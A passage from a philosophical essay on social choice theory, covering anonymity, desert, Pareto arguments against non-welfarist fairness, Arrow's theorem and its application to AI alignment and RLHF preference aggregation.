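The same point is easier to see within a single profile. If each alternative is a full description of the world, there is only one profile, so one can't hold the alternatives fixed and swap the people. Mongin proposed adding the swapped versions of the profile to the domain anyway. Blackorby and colleagues keep the single profile and compare alternatives within it. Under their single-profile anonymity, two alternatives are equally good if the facts about society are the same in both and rearranging the people in one gives the utilities and attributes in the other.

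Their example has two people and three alternatives, with freedom of speech in all of them. H means hardworking and N means not hardworking.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | utility 1, H | utility 0, N |
| y | utility 0, H | utility 1, N |
| z | utility 0, N | utility 1, H |

Alternative z is x with the two people's places swapped, so by single-profile anonymity x and z are equally good. In both z and y, person 1 has utility 0 and person 2 has utility 1, so by Pareto indifference z and y are equally good. By transitivity, x and y are equally good. Society must therefore be indifferent between an outcome in which the hardworking person does well and one in which the other person does.

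A defender of desert can accept that x and z are equally good, since the hardworking person has 1 and the other has 0 in both. But she rejects the claim that z and y are equally good. Each person has the same utility in z as in y, and the only difference is who worked. She thinks z is better because the person who is better off in z has earned it. If she counts the worker's utility twice, x and z each score 2 and y scores 1. Her ranking is transitive and satisfies single-profile anonymity, so Pareto indifference is the only one of the three requirements it violates.

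Some philosophers' theories of value follow this pattern. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* describes Fred Feldman's view that the value of a state of affairs depends on the fit between the well-being people receive and what they deserve. If hard work makes a person deserve more, the fit is better in z than in y.

Thomas Hurka, in *desert holistic and individualistic* (2014), discusses a principle that gives value only to combinations of states within one person's life, such as virtue together with pleasure. He writes about moral virtue, but the same structure applies to hard work. We can assign one value to "worked and has 1", another to "did not work and has 0", and so on, then add up the values of the lives. Alternatives x and z contain the same two kinds of life, so they get the same total regardless of who lives which life. Alternative y contains two other kinds, and its total can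 be lower.

So a welfarist can't accuse the defender of desert of partiality, and has to object instead that z isn't better than y for either person. This objection relies on Goodin's principle, which philosophers also call the Slogan. Appeals to impartiality don't settle whether the principle is true. Larry Temkin rejects it, with proportional justice as his central example, while Ramsay (2005) defends it in *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*.

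### When there is no third alternative

Without z, society has only x and y to rank, and it could put x first. Pareto indifference doesn't apply, because the two alternatives have different utility lists. Single-profile anonymity doesn't apply either, because person 1 is hardworking in both, so y is not x with the people rearranged. The ranking therefore satisfies both conditions and is formally welfarist, yet it puts (1, 0) above (0, 1).

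Blackorby and colleagues therefore add a richness condition. Whenever a utility list and a rearrangement of it both occur among the alternatives, two alternatives with those lists must have the same facts about society and have their attributes rearranged in the same way as the utilities. In the example, richness guarantees that an alternative like z exists. Given richness, a ranking satisfies Pareto indifference and single-profile anonymity if and only if it follows an ordering of utility lists that treats all rearrangements of a list as equally good.

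A manager dividing a bonus has no z because the past is fixed, which also left a gap in the welfarism theorem. She can therefore rank the division that suits Mira above its mirror image without violating either condition. This gives little support to rewarding effort, because both conditions would equally allow her to favour Mira for being her niece, or Paul for doing nothing.

If someone accuses her of favouritism, she would naturally reply that she would have favoured Paul had he done the work, which brings z back into consideration. If she then ranks all three alternatives together, with x and z equal and y below them, she puts z above y and violates Pareto indifference. Her other option is never to compare outcomes across the two pasts, and she doesn't need to do so to divide a bonus.

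Richness is more plausible if the alternatives are all possible histories of the world, since there is surely a possible history in which Paul worked and Mira did not. A defender of richness should describe circumstances in general terms, because there is certainly a possible history in which Paul has rich parents and Mira has poor ones, but it's doubtful whether there is one in which Paul is the child of Mira's parents.

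### Impartiality without ties

All of this assumes that impartiality requires ties between rearranged lists. Nebel questions that assumption with an example involving a hundred people. In outcome w, person 1 has utility 100 and the others have 1, 2 and so on up to 99. In outcome v, person 1 has 1 and the others have 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Each outcome contains every number from 1 to 100 once, so anonymity as ties implies that they are equally good. But person 1 is 99 units worse off in v than in w, while each of the others is only 1 unit better off. Someone who thinks it is more important to spare one person a severe harm than to spare any number of people a slight one would choose w. That choice can be impartial, because they would protect anyone in person 1's place.

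Nebel thinks impartiality requires something else, which he calls invariance. If people trade places in every option, the choice must stay the same except for that trade. A chooser violates invariance by protecting person 1 in the original case but abandoning person 2 after the two trade places.

Nebel proves that the two requirements are equivalent given a finite population, a transitive ranking of all utility lists, and a domain that contains the swapped profiles. Otherwise, a rule can satisfy either requirement without the other. In his example of ties without impartiality, two people face the lists (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Whenever (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both available, the rule accepts both or neither. But when the options are (0, 2) and (1, 1), it accepts only (0, 2), and when they are (2, 0) and (1, 1), it accepts both. The unequal list therefore beats equality if it favors person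 2 but only ties with it if it favors person 1, which is hard to explain from an impartial point of view.

Nebel also points out a tension between anonymity as ties and Goodin's principle, both of which welfarists want. It arises when some lives are not comparable. Suppose that neither a musician's life nor a doctor's is better than the other, and that a small improvement to either doesn't change this. In one outcome Mira is a musician and Paul a doctor. In a second, she is the doctor and he the musician, and both lives are slightly better than the corresponding lives in the first. The second outcome is not better than the first for either of them. But swapping their lives in the first outcome gives a third, which ties with the first by anonymity. The second outcome is better than the third for both Mira and Paul, so it is better overall by weak Pareto. By transitivity, it is then also better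 than the first, which violates Goodin's principle. A welfarist can avoid this by assuming that all lives are comparable, as Blackorby and colleagues do when they represent well-being with numbers, or by replacing ties with invariance.

In infinite populations, anonymity can also conflict with strong Pareto, the principle that a change is an improvement if some people gain and nobody loses. Suppose people are numbered with all the whole numbers, including the negative ones, and everyone from 0 upwards has utility 1 while everyone below 0 has utility 0. If each person is then given the utility of the person numbered one higher, person −1 rises from 0 to 1 and nobody loses, so the new distribution is better by strong Pareto. But it is also a rearrangement of the old one, so by anonymity the two are equally good. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation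 Invariance* (2024) drops anonymity for this reason and keeps the weaker requirement that rearranging two distributions in the same way leaves their relative ranking unchanged. The theorems of Blackorby and colleagues concern finite societies, where this conflict can't arise.

### Neutrality, votes and missing names

Anonymity is easy to confuse with neutrality, which is about alternatives rather than people. In voting theory, a neutral rule doesn't favour an alternative because of its name. A committee that breaks ties in favour of the status quo is not neutral, and one that lets the chair break ties is not anonymous. Blackorby and colleagues use a much more demanding condition, strong neutrality, under which the ranking of two alternatives may depend only on their utility lists, not on their names or attributes. Given unlimited domain, this amounts to welfarism. Neither strong neutrality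 nor anonymity implies the other, since counting Mira twice violates only anonymity, while adding up utilities and giving 3 extra points to the division used last year violates only strong neutrality.

One person, one vote is one way to satisfy anonymity, but an anonymous rule need not give everyone equal influence in each case. The worst-off rule is anonymous, yet it may let a tiny gain for one badly off person outweigh large losses for a thousand others. A panel that gives doctors two votes each violates standard anonymity, but it can satisfy joint anonymity if anyone who became a doctor would get the second vote.

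Removing names from data is neither necessary nor sufficient for counting people equally. A committee can vote by show of hands and still count each vote equally, and a developer can delete every name from a file of feedback and still give some people more say than others. Suppose Mira supplies 70 comparisons between responses A and B and always picks A, while Paul supplies 30 and always picks B. A reward model fitted to the pooled file scores A higher. If Mira and Paul swapped preferences but not numbers of comparisons, it would score B higher, so the method violates standard anonymity even though the file contains no names. It satisfies joint anonymity, because swapping the numbers as well would leave the file unchanged. The developer would still have to explain why people who answer more questions should have more say.

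## The Pareto argument against rewarding effort for its own sake

A believer in desert won't accept Goodin's principle. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, start instead from the weak Pareto principle that one alternative is better than another if everyone is better off in it. This principle is much harder to deny, and they argue that anyone who gives independent weight to something other than utility will sometimes have to violate it.

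Suppose the manager adds up utilities and gives 1 extra point to any alternative in which pay followed effort.

| | Mira's utility | Paul's utility | Did pay follow effort? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | yes | 11 |
| b | 5 | 5 | no | 10 |
| c | 5.1 | 5.1 | no | 10.2 |

She ranks a above c, although both Mira and Paul are better off in c. Making the extra point smaller doesn't avoid this. If it were 0.001, she would still choose a over an alternative that gave each of them 0.0004 more.

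The general proof also uses three alternatives. If a rule gives effort independent weight, it must rank some alternative above another because of effort, even though each person has the same utility in both, as it ranks a above b. The third alternative is the lower-ranked one with the same small amount added to everyone's share of a good they all want more of, such as money. Everyone is better off in the third alternative than in the higher-ranked one. But if the added amount is small enough, the rule still ranks the third alternative below the higher-ranked one, so it violates weak Pareto. This step relies on continuity, the assumption that a small enough change in the good never reverses a strict ranking.

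Mira could be equally well off whether or not her pay followed her effort. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, show how this can happen with an example from accident law. Under one regime, wrongdoers compensate their victims. Under the other, wrongdoers pay higher fines instead and social insurance covers the victims' losses, so everyone is as well off as under the first. If the second regime is also slightly cheaper to run and everyone gets a penny of the savings, someone who believes wrongdoers should compensate their victims has to prefer the first regime, even though it leaves everyone worse off.

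Kaplow and Shavell also have a simpler argument for cases in which everyone is similarly placed. If all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, and face the same costs, any legal rule affects them all equally. So whenever a rule with lower total well-being is chosen because it is fairer, everyone is worse off. They think such cases matter because applying the Golden Rule or the veil of ignorance involves imagining ourselves similarly placed. This argument doesn't need continuity, but it assumes that fairness sometimes outweighs a gain in well-being.

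### Extra points for the outcome, or extra weight for the worker

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on the 2001 article, accept the theorem but object that it concerns a single society with a single profile of utilities. Welfarism also requires the same ordering for all profiles, and deriving that from weak Pareto takes further assumptions, such as independence.

The theorem does not rule out the earlier rule that counts the worker's utility four times, even though that rule's rankings depend on who did the work. Raising both utilities always raises the score, so the rule never violates weak Pareto within one firm. It ranks c above a, by 25.5 to 25.

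In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) accept the objection but call it irrelevant, because the principles they are attacking don't work this way. People who think the punishment should fit the crime would prefer a regime where punishments always fit to one where they never do, even if utilities were identical in both. They also wouldn't be content if each society looked only at utilities but used a different formula.

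This is convincing for punishment but less so for effort. Someone who says that Mira deserves more may mean that an outcome is better when pay matches work, which is the view behind the extra point, or that Mira's gains should count for more than Paul's because she did the work. The theorem applies to the second view only if the manager also compares pasts in which different people did the work. The list (5, 4) with Mira as the worker scores 24, while (5.1, 4.1) with Paul as the worker scores 21.5, so the manager would then prefer the first list even though it is worse for both.

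In a footnote to their 2000 article, Kaplow and Shavell come close to allowing the second view. They say that they don't formally limit which distributive principles a welfarist may use, and that one could even give more to Joe because he is tall, although the spirit of some of their arguments would rule out many such principles. The same permission would let a welfarist give more to Mira because of her evenings. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, objects that the word "welfarism" means little if it admits all the information that can affect how utility is distributed.

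Kaplow and Shavell could answer that a notion of fairness has no independent weight if it never favors one regime over another when each person is equally well off under both. But Chang points out that information irrelevant to that comparison can still matter in others, as Mira's work does under the rule that gives the worker extra weight.

### A penny against any amount of unfairness

The proof uses continuity only to derive Pareto indifference from weak Pareto. Someone who rejects continuity can keep weak Pareto and still prefer a to b, for instance by ranking alternatives by total utility and using effort only to break ties. This rule is discontinuous because it prefers the unfair alternative whenever that gives each person more utility, however small the gain, but prefers the fair one when the gain is zero.

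Kaplow and Shavell think nobody who takes fairness seriously would want such a rule, because any saving, even a billionth of a cent per person, would outweigh any amount of unfairness. The theorem still applies to slightly less extreme rules, since even a rule that gives costs a trillion times the weight of fairness is continuous.

They are right about tie-breakers, but Chang's own proposal gives fairness much more weight. He starts with the fairest alternative and gives everyone a right to it, which they can waive. Society departs from it only if everyone gains. Suppose that a, with utilities (5, 5), is the fairest alternative. If c offers (5.1, 5.1), Mira and Paul both waive their rights, and society chooses c. But if c offers (9, 4.9), Paul refuses and society keeps a, even though the sum would have risen from 10 to 13.9. The ranking jumps at the point where Paul starts to benefit, as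 one would expect if the right is his to waive.

Chang's proposal can give one person a great deal of power, and Kaplow and Shavell base an objection on this, using three regimes. In A, Bill is very rich, everyone else is close to starvation, and nobody's rights are violated. In B, a trivial violation of Bill's rights costs him one cent, and everyone else is far better off. In C, there is no violation, but Bill is much worse off than in A, while the others are better off than in A and worse off than in B. They argue that Chang must rank A above B because of Bill's right, B above C because everyone prefers it, and C above A because of overall welfare, which makes the rankings circular. If only A and B are available, Bill's veto keeps everyone else close to starvation, but adding C as an option leads to B being chosen.

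Chang replies that this attacks a straw man, since any reasonable theory of fairness would count so much starvation against A before giving anyone a right to it. This answers the example but doesn't remove the dependence on a third option, which Chang defends with Sen's case of a prude and a lewd reader. The prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader read it. The lewd reader most wants the prude to read it. The prude has a right not to read, so society ranks "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". But if the lewd reader is able and entitled to read the book, the prude would rather waive his right, and the ranking reverses.

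Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd, because the lewd reader never reads the book. It looks less absurd as an account of bargaining, where what people agree to depends on what will happen if they refuse. In practice, though, someone has to find out which alternatives are feasible, and people may spend money making an option feasible just to use it as a threat. Chang says his theory could take such costs into account.

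### What everyone's agreement is worth

Kaplow and Shavell state their theorem in terms of what everyone prefers, and mostly treat people as better off in the alternative they prefer. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, separates the claim that only well-being matters from the claim that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. A person can accept either claim without the other.

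Taggart imagines a theorist who believes that everyone's well-being depends only on how many potatoes are in the Grand Canyon. On this view, each extra potato makes everyone better off, so society should subsidise potato farming and build more roads to the canyon. This view satisfies weak Pareto. The principle is therefore only as good as the account of well-being used with it, and Taggart argues that the Pareto argument gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics.

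People can also agree because they are misinformed, even without such an odd theory. Suppose the firm offers to replace the $1,000 with a promotion for one of the two colleagues. Mira and Paul both prefer this, because each is certain of getting the job. They can't both be right, so their agreement doesn't show that both will be better off. It therefore gives the manager little reason to abandon a division she considers fair.

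People can also agree to favour fairness, as both colleagues did when they wanted Mira to have the $700. If they would both give up the extra 0.1 in c so that pay follows effort, and their all-things-considered preferences count, they unanimously choose a, the alternative that the Pareto argument was supposed to exclude.

Kaplow and Shavell accept that people can have a taste for fairness and that satisfying it adds to their well-being. If fair pay makes Mira and Paul happier, their utilities in a should already have been higher than 5, and the manager's extra point would count that happiness twice. But some beliefs about fairness are not tastes of this kind.

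Chang would exclude what he calls external preferences, such as those based on racial hostility, and count only personal ones. Kaplow and Shavell object that external preferences are usually defined as any preferences about other people, so excluding them would also exclude love for one's children and the enjoyment of conversation. They add that ignoring a sadist's pleasures makes him look worse off than he is, so a rule that favours the worse off may give him more resources, some of which he will spend on sadism. This is a good reason to be careful about excluding preferences when measuring how well off someone is, but it doesn't show that a preference for other people's suffering is a reason to satisfy it.

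When people are well informed and the utilities describe only their own lives, unanimity is a strong reason to choose an option, especially in the case of effort. We usually think the firm owes Mira a bonus for hard work, but in c she is better off without it. Kaplow and Shavell observe that many notions of fairness seem to come from concern for people who might be treated unfairly, and that applying these notions consistently can harm those same people. A retributivist may answer that punishment isn't meant to benefit the criminal, but it would be strange to use a similar argument to insist on a reward that leaves Mira worse off.

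### Breaking ties, and an AI system's own judgement

Weak Pareto still lets effort decide between alternatives that utilities leave level. How often this happens depends on a theorem that the economist Kevin Roberts published in 1980. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, summarise it and apply it to AI. Suppose a rule satisfies unlimited domain, binary independence and weak Pareto, and uses only the comparisons of utility that are meaningful. Then there is a function W of utility lists such that the rule ranks x above y whenever W is higher for x. Nothing else can matter unless W is equal. (If W is one person's utility, attributes count only when that dictator is indifferent.)

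Two outcomes can have the same W even when people's utilities differ between them. If W is the sum, (6, 3) and (5, 4) tie at 9, and the manager may choose between them based on Mira's evenings. If W is the lowest utility, (5, 4) ties with (9, 4). The manager could then choose (5, 4) because of some fact about who worked, which would leave Mira 4 units worse off and help nobody. Weak Pareto allows this because Paul would gain nothing from (9, 4). Requiring continuity would rule out all such tie-breaking, as it did in Kaplow and Shavell's proof.

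Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider an AI system that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates and public spending. They classify the system's own judgement as non-welfare information, so by Roberts's theorem it can only break ties. They conclude that this judgement cannot harm society. That is true if W measures what is good for society, but Mira might disagree if W is the lowest utility.

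On their definition, a system is aligned only if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare over time, with later periods discounted by a factor γ. For W they use a family of averages:

W_q = ((1/N) Σ uᵢ^q)^(1/q)

Here N is the number of people and uᵢ is the utility of person i. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as q falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. The system surveys a sample of people about how well off they would be in possible future states, and uses a world model to predict how likely its actions are to lead to each state. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, in any state, its expected social welfare is within ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ.

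Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists if the world model is accurate enough. The divergence between its predictions and the true probabilities (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure) must be less than

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

where ΔW is the gap between the highest and lowest possible discounted totals. If γ is 0.9 and ε is a tenth of that gap, the limit is about 0.000000125. Suppose a tax cut really has a 50% chance of causing a recession and nothing else is uncertain. The model's estimate would have to be within about 0.025 percentage points of 50%.

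The existence theorem doesn't cover the worst-off rule, which gives the most help to people whose circumstances have left them at the bottom. If one person in a million is worse off than everyone else, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 99.9% chance of missing them, and the system would then overestimate W.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that a sufficiently accurate world model is available in most realistic settings. They suggest using a less accurate world model to restrict another AI system, such as one built on a language model. Their method allows an action only if, with high probability, it leads to a state from which the best policy could still reach a chosen minimum of expected welfare. The less accurate the world model, the fewer actions the method allows, until the system takes no action at all.

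This safeguard gives the AI much more freedom than the theorem about ties. The system may choose any action that passes, even if another offers far more social welfare. A model strongly disposed to reward hard work could therefore do so even if this left everyone worse off, as long as expected welfare stayed above the minimum. Approximate alignment also leaves some freedom, since the system may give up as much as ε of expected welfare to satisfy other criteria. Only exact alignment would limit this freedom to choosing between tied actions.

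## Arrow's theorem: what utilities cannot settle without comparisons between people

Both the sum and the worst-off rule require the manager to compare Mira with Paul. Arrow's impossibility theorem applies when she can't make such comparisons. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, utilities are ordinal and not comparable between people, and the social ranking is always transitive. Then any rule that satisfies unlimited domain, binary independence and weak Pareto has a dictator, a person whose strict preference between any two alternatives is always society's too.

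The condition on utilities requires the social ranking to stay the same when we apply an increasing function, such as doubling or cubing, to anyone's utilities, even if we use a different function for each person. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call a comparison of utilities meaningful only if no such change affects whether it is true. "Mira is better off with $500 than with $300" meets this standard, but "Mira is better off than Paul under the equal split" does not, because doubling Paul's utility from 4 to 8 makes it false.

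The lack of comparisons between people matters for circumstance as well as for effort. A welfarist who wants to help people who started badly does so because they are worse off or because help does more for them, and she can't claim either without comparing people.

### Why one person wins every conflict

The reason for the dictator is easiest to see if we add Pareto indifference, because the welfarism theorem then applies and the manager needs only an ordering of utility lists. Suppose the manager prefers the equal split, (5, 4), to $700 for Mira, (6, 1), because Mira would gain only 1 from the switch and Paul would lose 3. If we multiply Mira's utilities by 100, the lists become (500, 4) and (600, 1), so Mira would gain 100 and Paul would still lose 3. But by assumption this rescaling changes nothing meaningful, so the manager must still prefer the equal split.

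Rescaling can turn any pair of lists on which Mira and Paul disagree into any other such pair, so the manager has to settle all their disagreements the same way. Either Mira always wins, Paul always wins, or they always tie. They can't always tie, because if (5, 4) tied with both (6, 1) and (7, 2), those two would tie with each other, although both people are better off in (7, 2). So one of them always wins. If it is Paul, his preference also decides when Mira is indifferent. For example, (5, 4) beats (6, 3) because Paul wins disagreements, and (6, 3) beats (5, 2) by weak Pareto, so (5, 4) beats (5, 2).

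With more people, the argument applies to groups. By weak Pareto, everyone together gets their way. Take any group that wins when its members agree and everybody else disagrees, divide it into parts A and B, and suppose people rank three alternatives like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | x | y | z |
| Part B | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

The whole group prefers y to z, so y beats z. If y beats x, part B has won alone, since everyone else prefers x to y. If y doesn't beat x, then x is at least as good as y and therefore better than z, so part A has won alone. Either way, a smaller group has won against everyone else, and we can rescale utilities to show that it wins every such conflict. We can keep dividing the winning group until it has one member.

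Blackorby and Bossert add that if the ordering of lists is also continuous, only the dictator's utility counts, even when the dictator is indifferent. If we require anonymity, no ordering remains.

### Why cardinal utility doesn't help

If utility is cardinal, Mira's row also shows that she would lose twice as much by moving from the equal split to $300 as she would gain by moving to $700. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, so a rule that meets Arrow's conditions cannot use this information to strike a compromise.

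The proof starts from binary independence, which lets the manager use only two numbers for each person when she compares two alternatives. Cardinal utility allows us to multiply a person's numbers by any positive factor and add any constant, which can turn two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying Mira's 5 and 6 by 99 and subtracting 494 gives 1 and 100. So for a single pair, cardinal utility contains no more information than ordinal utility does. The fact about Mira's gains and losses involves three alternatives, and binary independence doesn't let the manager look at the third.

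She could use it if she gave up binary independence. Suppose she rescales each person's utilities so that the worst division gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then adds them up. The equal split scores 0.67 for Mira and 0.75 for Paul, or 1.42 in total, while the other two divisions score 1 each. This method needs no information about how Mira's utilities compare with Paul's. But suppose Mira would be as happy with $300 as with $500. Then the equal split is also her worst division, and its total drops to 0.75. It now ranks below $700 for Mira, although nobody feels any differently about those two divisions. (The economist John Harsanyi found another use for cardinal utility, based on people's choices between lotteries.)

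### Which comparisons permit which rules

Most economists avoid Arrow's conclusion by allowing comparisons between people. The comparisons they allow then limit the rules they can use.

| What the manager can compare | Rules she can use |
|---|---|
| Nothing between people | One person decides |
| Levels | The worst-off rule and its relatives |
| Gains and losses | The sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | The sum, the worst-off rule and its relatives |
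| All of these, measured from a meaningful zero | Also intermediate rules, such as adding square roots |

Adding 10 to all of Paul's utilities shows how the second and third rows differ. The sums become 19, 17 and 18, so the order of the three divisions stays the same. But Paul is now never the worse-off person, so the worst-off rule switches from the equal split to $700 for Mira. The sum doesn't require comparing people's levels of utility, but with three people it requires more than an ordering of gains and losses, as Fleurbaey (2003) points out in *On the informational basis of social choice*. Suppose Mira gains more than Paul loses, and Paul loses more than a third colleague, Nadia. The sum rises if Mira gains 9 and the others lose 4 and 3, but falls if she gains only 5.

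If only levels are comparable, the only rules that satisfy anonymity, weak Pareto and continuity are those that rank outcomes by the utility at a fixed position in the distribution. According to Blackorby and Bossert, this could be the worst-off position, the best-off, or any in between. Leximin modifies the worst-off rule by comparing the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are equally well off. It therefore ranks (9, 4) above (5, 4), whereas a manager who follows the worst-off rule can choose (5, 4) if she breaks ties by effort. Leximin isn't continuous, though, since a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain higher up.

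Even when utility levels, gains and losses can all be compared between people, a few conditions rule out most ways of aggregating them. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for societies of at least three people that assumes anonymity, strong Pareto, a minimal concern for equality, and a ranking that ignores the utility levels of people whom a choice doesn't affect. The only rules that meet these conditions are leximin and rules that rank by the sum of utilities whenever the sums differ. If continuity replaces the concern for equality, the only rule left is to rank by the sum in every case.

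Many people would rather give the worse off some extra weight without giving them absolute priority, and this requires more information. Suppose a rule adds up the square roots of utilities. It ranks (5, 5), which scores 4.47, above (16, 0), which scores 4. Adding 9 to every utility gives (14, 14) and (25, 9), which score 7.48 and 8, so the order reverses. The rule therefore makes sense only if zero marks a definite point in how well a life goes. A manager who thinks Paul's difficult month should carry some weight without overriding everything else needs to know where that point is.

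### Comparing shares of goods

Fleurbaey proposes to avoid Arrow's impossibility result while keeping utilities ordinal and not comparable between people. He points out that Arrow's own independence condition combines two restrictions. The first is that only each person's ordering counts, and the second is binary independence. Economists usually relax the first, but Fleurbaey thinks relaxing the second is at least as promising.

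He gives an example in which Ann and Brian divide 11 units each of two goods.

| | Allocation x | Allocation y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's bundle | (4, 6) | (5, 7) |
| Brian's bundle | (7, 5) | (6, 4) |
| Ann's utility | 20 | 24 |
| Brian's utility | 24 | 20 |

Suppose Ann and Brian both value a unit of the second good three times as much as a unit of the first. Then each bundle in x is worth 22 units of the first good to both of them, so neither envies the other. In y, Ann's bundle is worth 26 and Brian's 18, so Brian would like to swap, and x looks fairer. If both instead value the first good three times as much as the second, the bundles in y are worth the same and Ann envies Brian in x, so y looks fairer. Fleurbaey chooses the utility functions so that the utilities in the table are the same in both cases. A rule that satisfies binary independence must therefore rank x and y the same way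 in both.

A rule that the economist Elisha Pazner proposed in 1979 does respond. For each person, it asks what fraction of all the available goods the person would consider as good as their own bundle. It then favours whoever has the lowest fraction. If Ω is the total supply and xᵢ is person i's bundle, the fraction is

vᵢ(xᵢ) = the smallest k such that person i finds kΩ at least as good as xᵢ

In the first case, the total supply is worth 44 units of the first good. Both people have a fraction of 50% in x, while in y Ann has 59% and Brian 41%, so the rule chooses x. In the second case the figures are reversed, and it chooses y. Rescaling anyone's utility makes no difference, because the fraction depends only on which bundles a person finds equally good (their indifference curves). The rule compares how large a share of the goods each person has, valued by that person's own preferences, rather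 than how happy each person is.

If Brian gets a generous share and is still dissatisfied, the rule gives him nothing extra. Fleurbaey thinks one can defend this on the ground that people are responsible for how satisfied they are. That is plausible if Brian is merely hard to please, but harsh if he is depressed, since depression is a circumstance he didn't choose. A defender of the rule could reply that Fleurbaey's framework allows the indifference curves to represent people's objective interests instead of their actual tastes, but then someone has to decide what those interests are.

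The rule also depends on what is available. Fleurbaey argues that it should, using an example with bread and water. Suppose there is only bread, and giving 10 loaves to Ann and 8 to Brian is better than giving 12 to Ann and 6 to Brian. Suppose also that these people are indifferent between the following amounts:

| | Bread | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | 8 |
| Ann | 10 | 6 |
| Brian | 8 | 12 |
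| Brian | 6 | 10 |

If the ranking of bread divisions must stay the same once water is available, Pareto indifference implies that giving Ann 6 units of water and Brian 12 is better than giving Ann 8 and Brian 10. Preferring a more equal division of bread therefore requires preferring a less equal division of water. If the ranking may not depend on which goods are available, the less equal division of water must be preferred even when there is no bread.

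Fleurbaey concludes that a rule that satisfies Pareto indifference must use at least one of three kinds of information: comparisons of utility, what is feasible, or what people think of infeasible alternatives. Otherwise it runs into Arrow's theorem again. Taking account of what is feasible seems reasonable when dividing goods, since a fair share of water should depend on how much there is.

### Adding attributes and keeping the dictator

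Nagahisa and Suga add a different kind of information. Their conditional welfarism sorts alternatives into groups by attributes other than welfare. They apply Pareto indifference only to alternatives in the same group, and they require transitivity only when the alternatives come from at most two groups. They weaken transitivity because different attributes may decide different comparisons. If religion and health decide between x and y, and health and marriage law decide between y and z, we can infer little about how to rank x and z, which differ in religion and marriage law.

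They keep weak Pareto, binary independence, and ordinal utilities without comparisons between people, and find that a dictator remains. Transitivity holds among any two alternatives from one group and a third from another, so Arrow's theorem gives a dictator over those three. (The general theorem doesn't need Pareto indifference, which only made the argument about Mira and Paul simpler.) The dictator's power then spreads to the other alternatives, except that it may not cover comparisons between alternatives that are each the only one in their group.

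Suppose the manager's attribute is whether pay follows effort, and each group contains several alternatives. If Paul is the dictator, the manager must rank the alternatives by Paul's utility and can use effort only to break ties. Mira's month of evenings then has no effect on how two alternatives are ranked if Paul prefers one of them.

Nagahisa and Suga also show what the manager could do if she gave up one of their conditions. If she could compare utilities between people, she could add them up and use effort to break ties. Without binary independence, she could use the Borda count, which gives an alternative points for its position in each person's ranking, and add a few points for fair pay. Majority voting with ties broken by attributes also avoids a dictator, but it can violate even the weaker form of transitivity. If she gave up weak Pareto, she could put the attribute first and then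 use utilities.

Fleurbaey's escape doesn't contradict this result, because he gives up binary independence and Nagahisa and Suga keep it. In Nagahisa and Suga's framework, an attribute belongs to an alternative and doesn't depend on anyone's utilities. It can make one alternative more attractive, but it can't show whether Mira's gain is larger than Paul's loss. Pazner's fractions, by contrast, let the manager weigh one person's position against another's, because they express both in terms of the same goods.

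Effort can make more difference if it is a fact about each person and varies between firms, as in the firms where different colleagues did the work. Arrow's theorem then applies to each firm separately, so each has a dictator, but different firms can have different dictators. The manager could let whoever did the work decide everything, and this rule even satisfies joint anonymity. But it is a crude way to reward effort, and she can't replace it with a rule that counts the worker's utility four times, because multiplying the other person's utilities by 100 would cancel that advantage. She can therefore use effort to decide whose preferences win, but she can't use it to reach a compromise without some way of comparing people's utilities.

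### What the theorem shows for AI

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied impossibility results from social choice theory to RLHF. He argued that no unique voting protocol can align AI systems universally through democratic processes, and recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and align models narrowly with particular groups of users. Disclosure is sensible because developers must give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and people may want to know which. Narrower groups help only if their members agree more, since Arrow's theorem applies even to two people.

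In 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* called results such as Arrow's theorem "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Voters choose between separate candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space, and the model changes as developers collect data. The paper still treats the theorem as a warning that no aggregation method will have every desirable property.

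That conclusion seems right, mainly because RLHF doesn't satisfy Arrow's conditions. With annotators of different kinds, it tends to rank responses as the Borda count would, which violates binary independence, so the theorem doesn't imply that RLHF has a dictator. The size of the output space is a weaker reason, because annotators who disagree about three responses still disagree about them when there are millions of others.

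The theorem also gives developers no reason to do without comparisons between people just because their data contain none. Fleurbaey imagines a utilitarian planner who learns that only levels of utility are available, with no information about gains and losses. It would be odd for her to become an egalitarian for that reason. She should keep her principle, accept that it will be hard to apply, and try to collect the missing data. Similarly, a developer who has only pairwise choices doesn't know how much is at stake for each person, but that is no reason to think the stakes don't matter.

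### Choosing a policy without comparing people

Some researchers build methods that need no comparisons between people. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers a system that has to choose a policy, a plan for what to do in each situation, for people with different reward functions. A reward function scores each action in each situation by how much a person values it. If the system adds up these functions and picks the best policy for the total, doubling one person's rewards may change the result, even though it doesn't change which policy is best for that person. An observer who infers people's rewards from their behaviour can't tell the original function from the doubled one.

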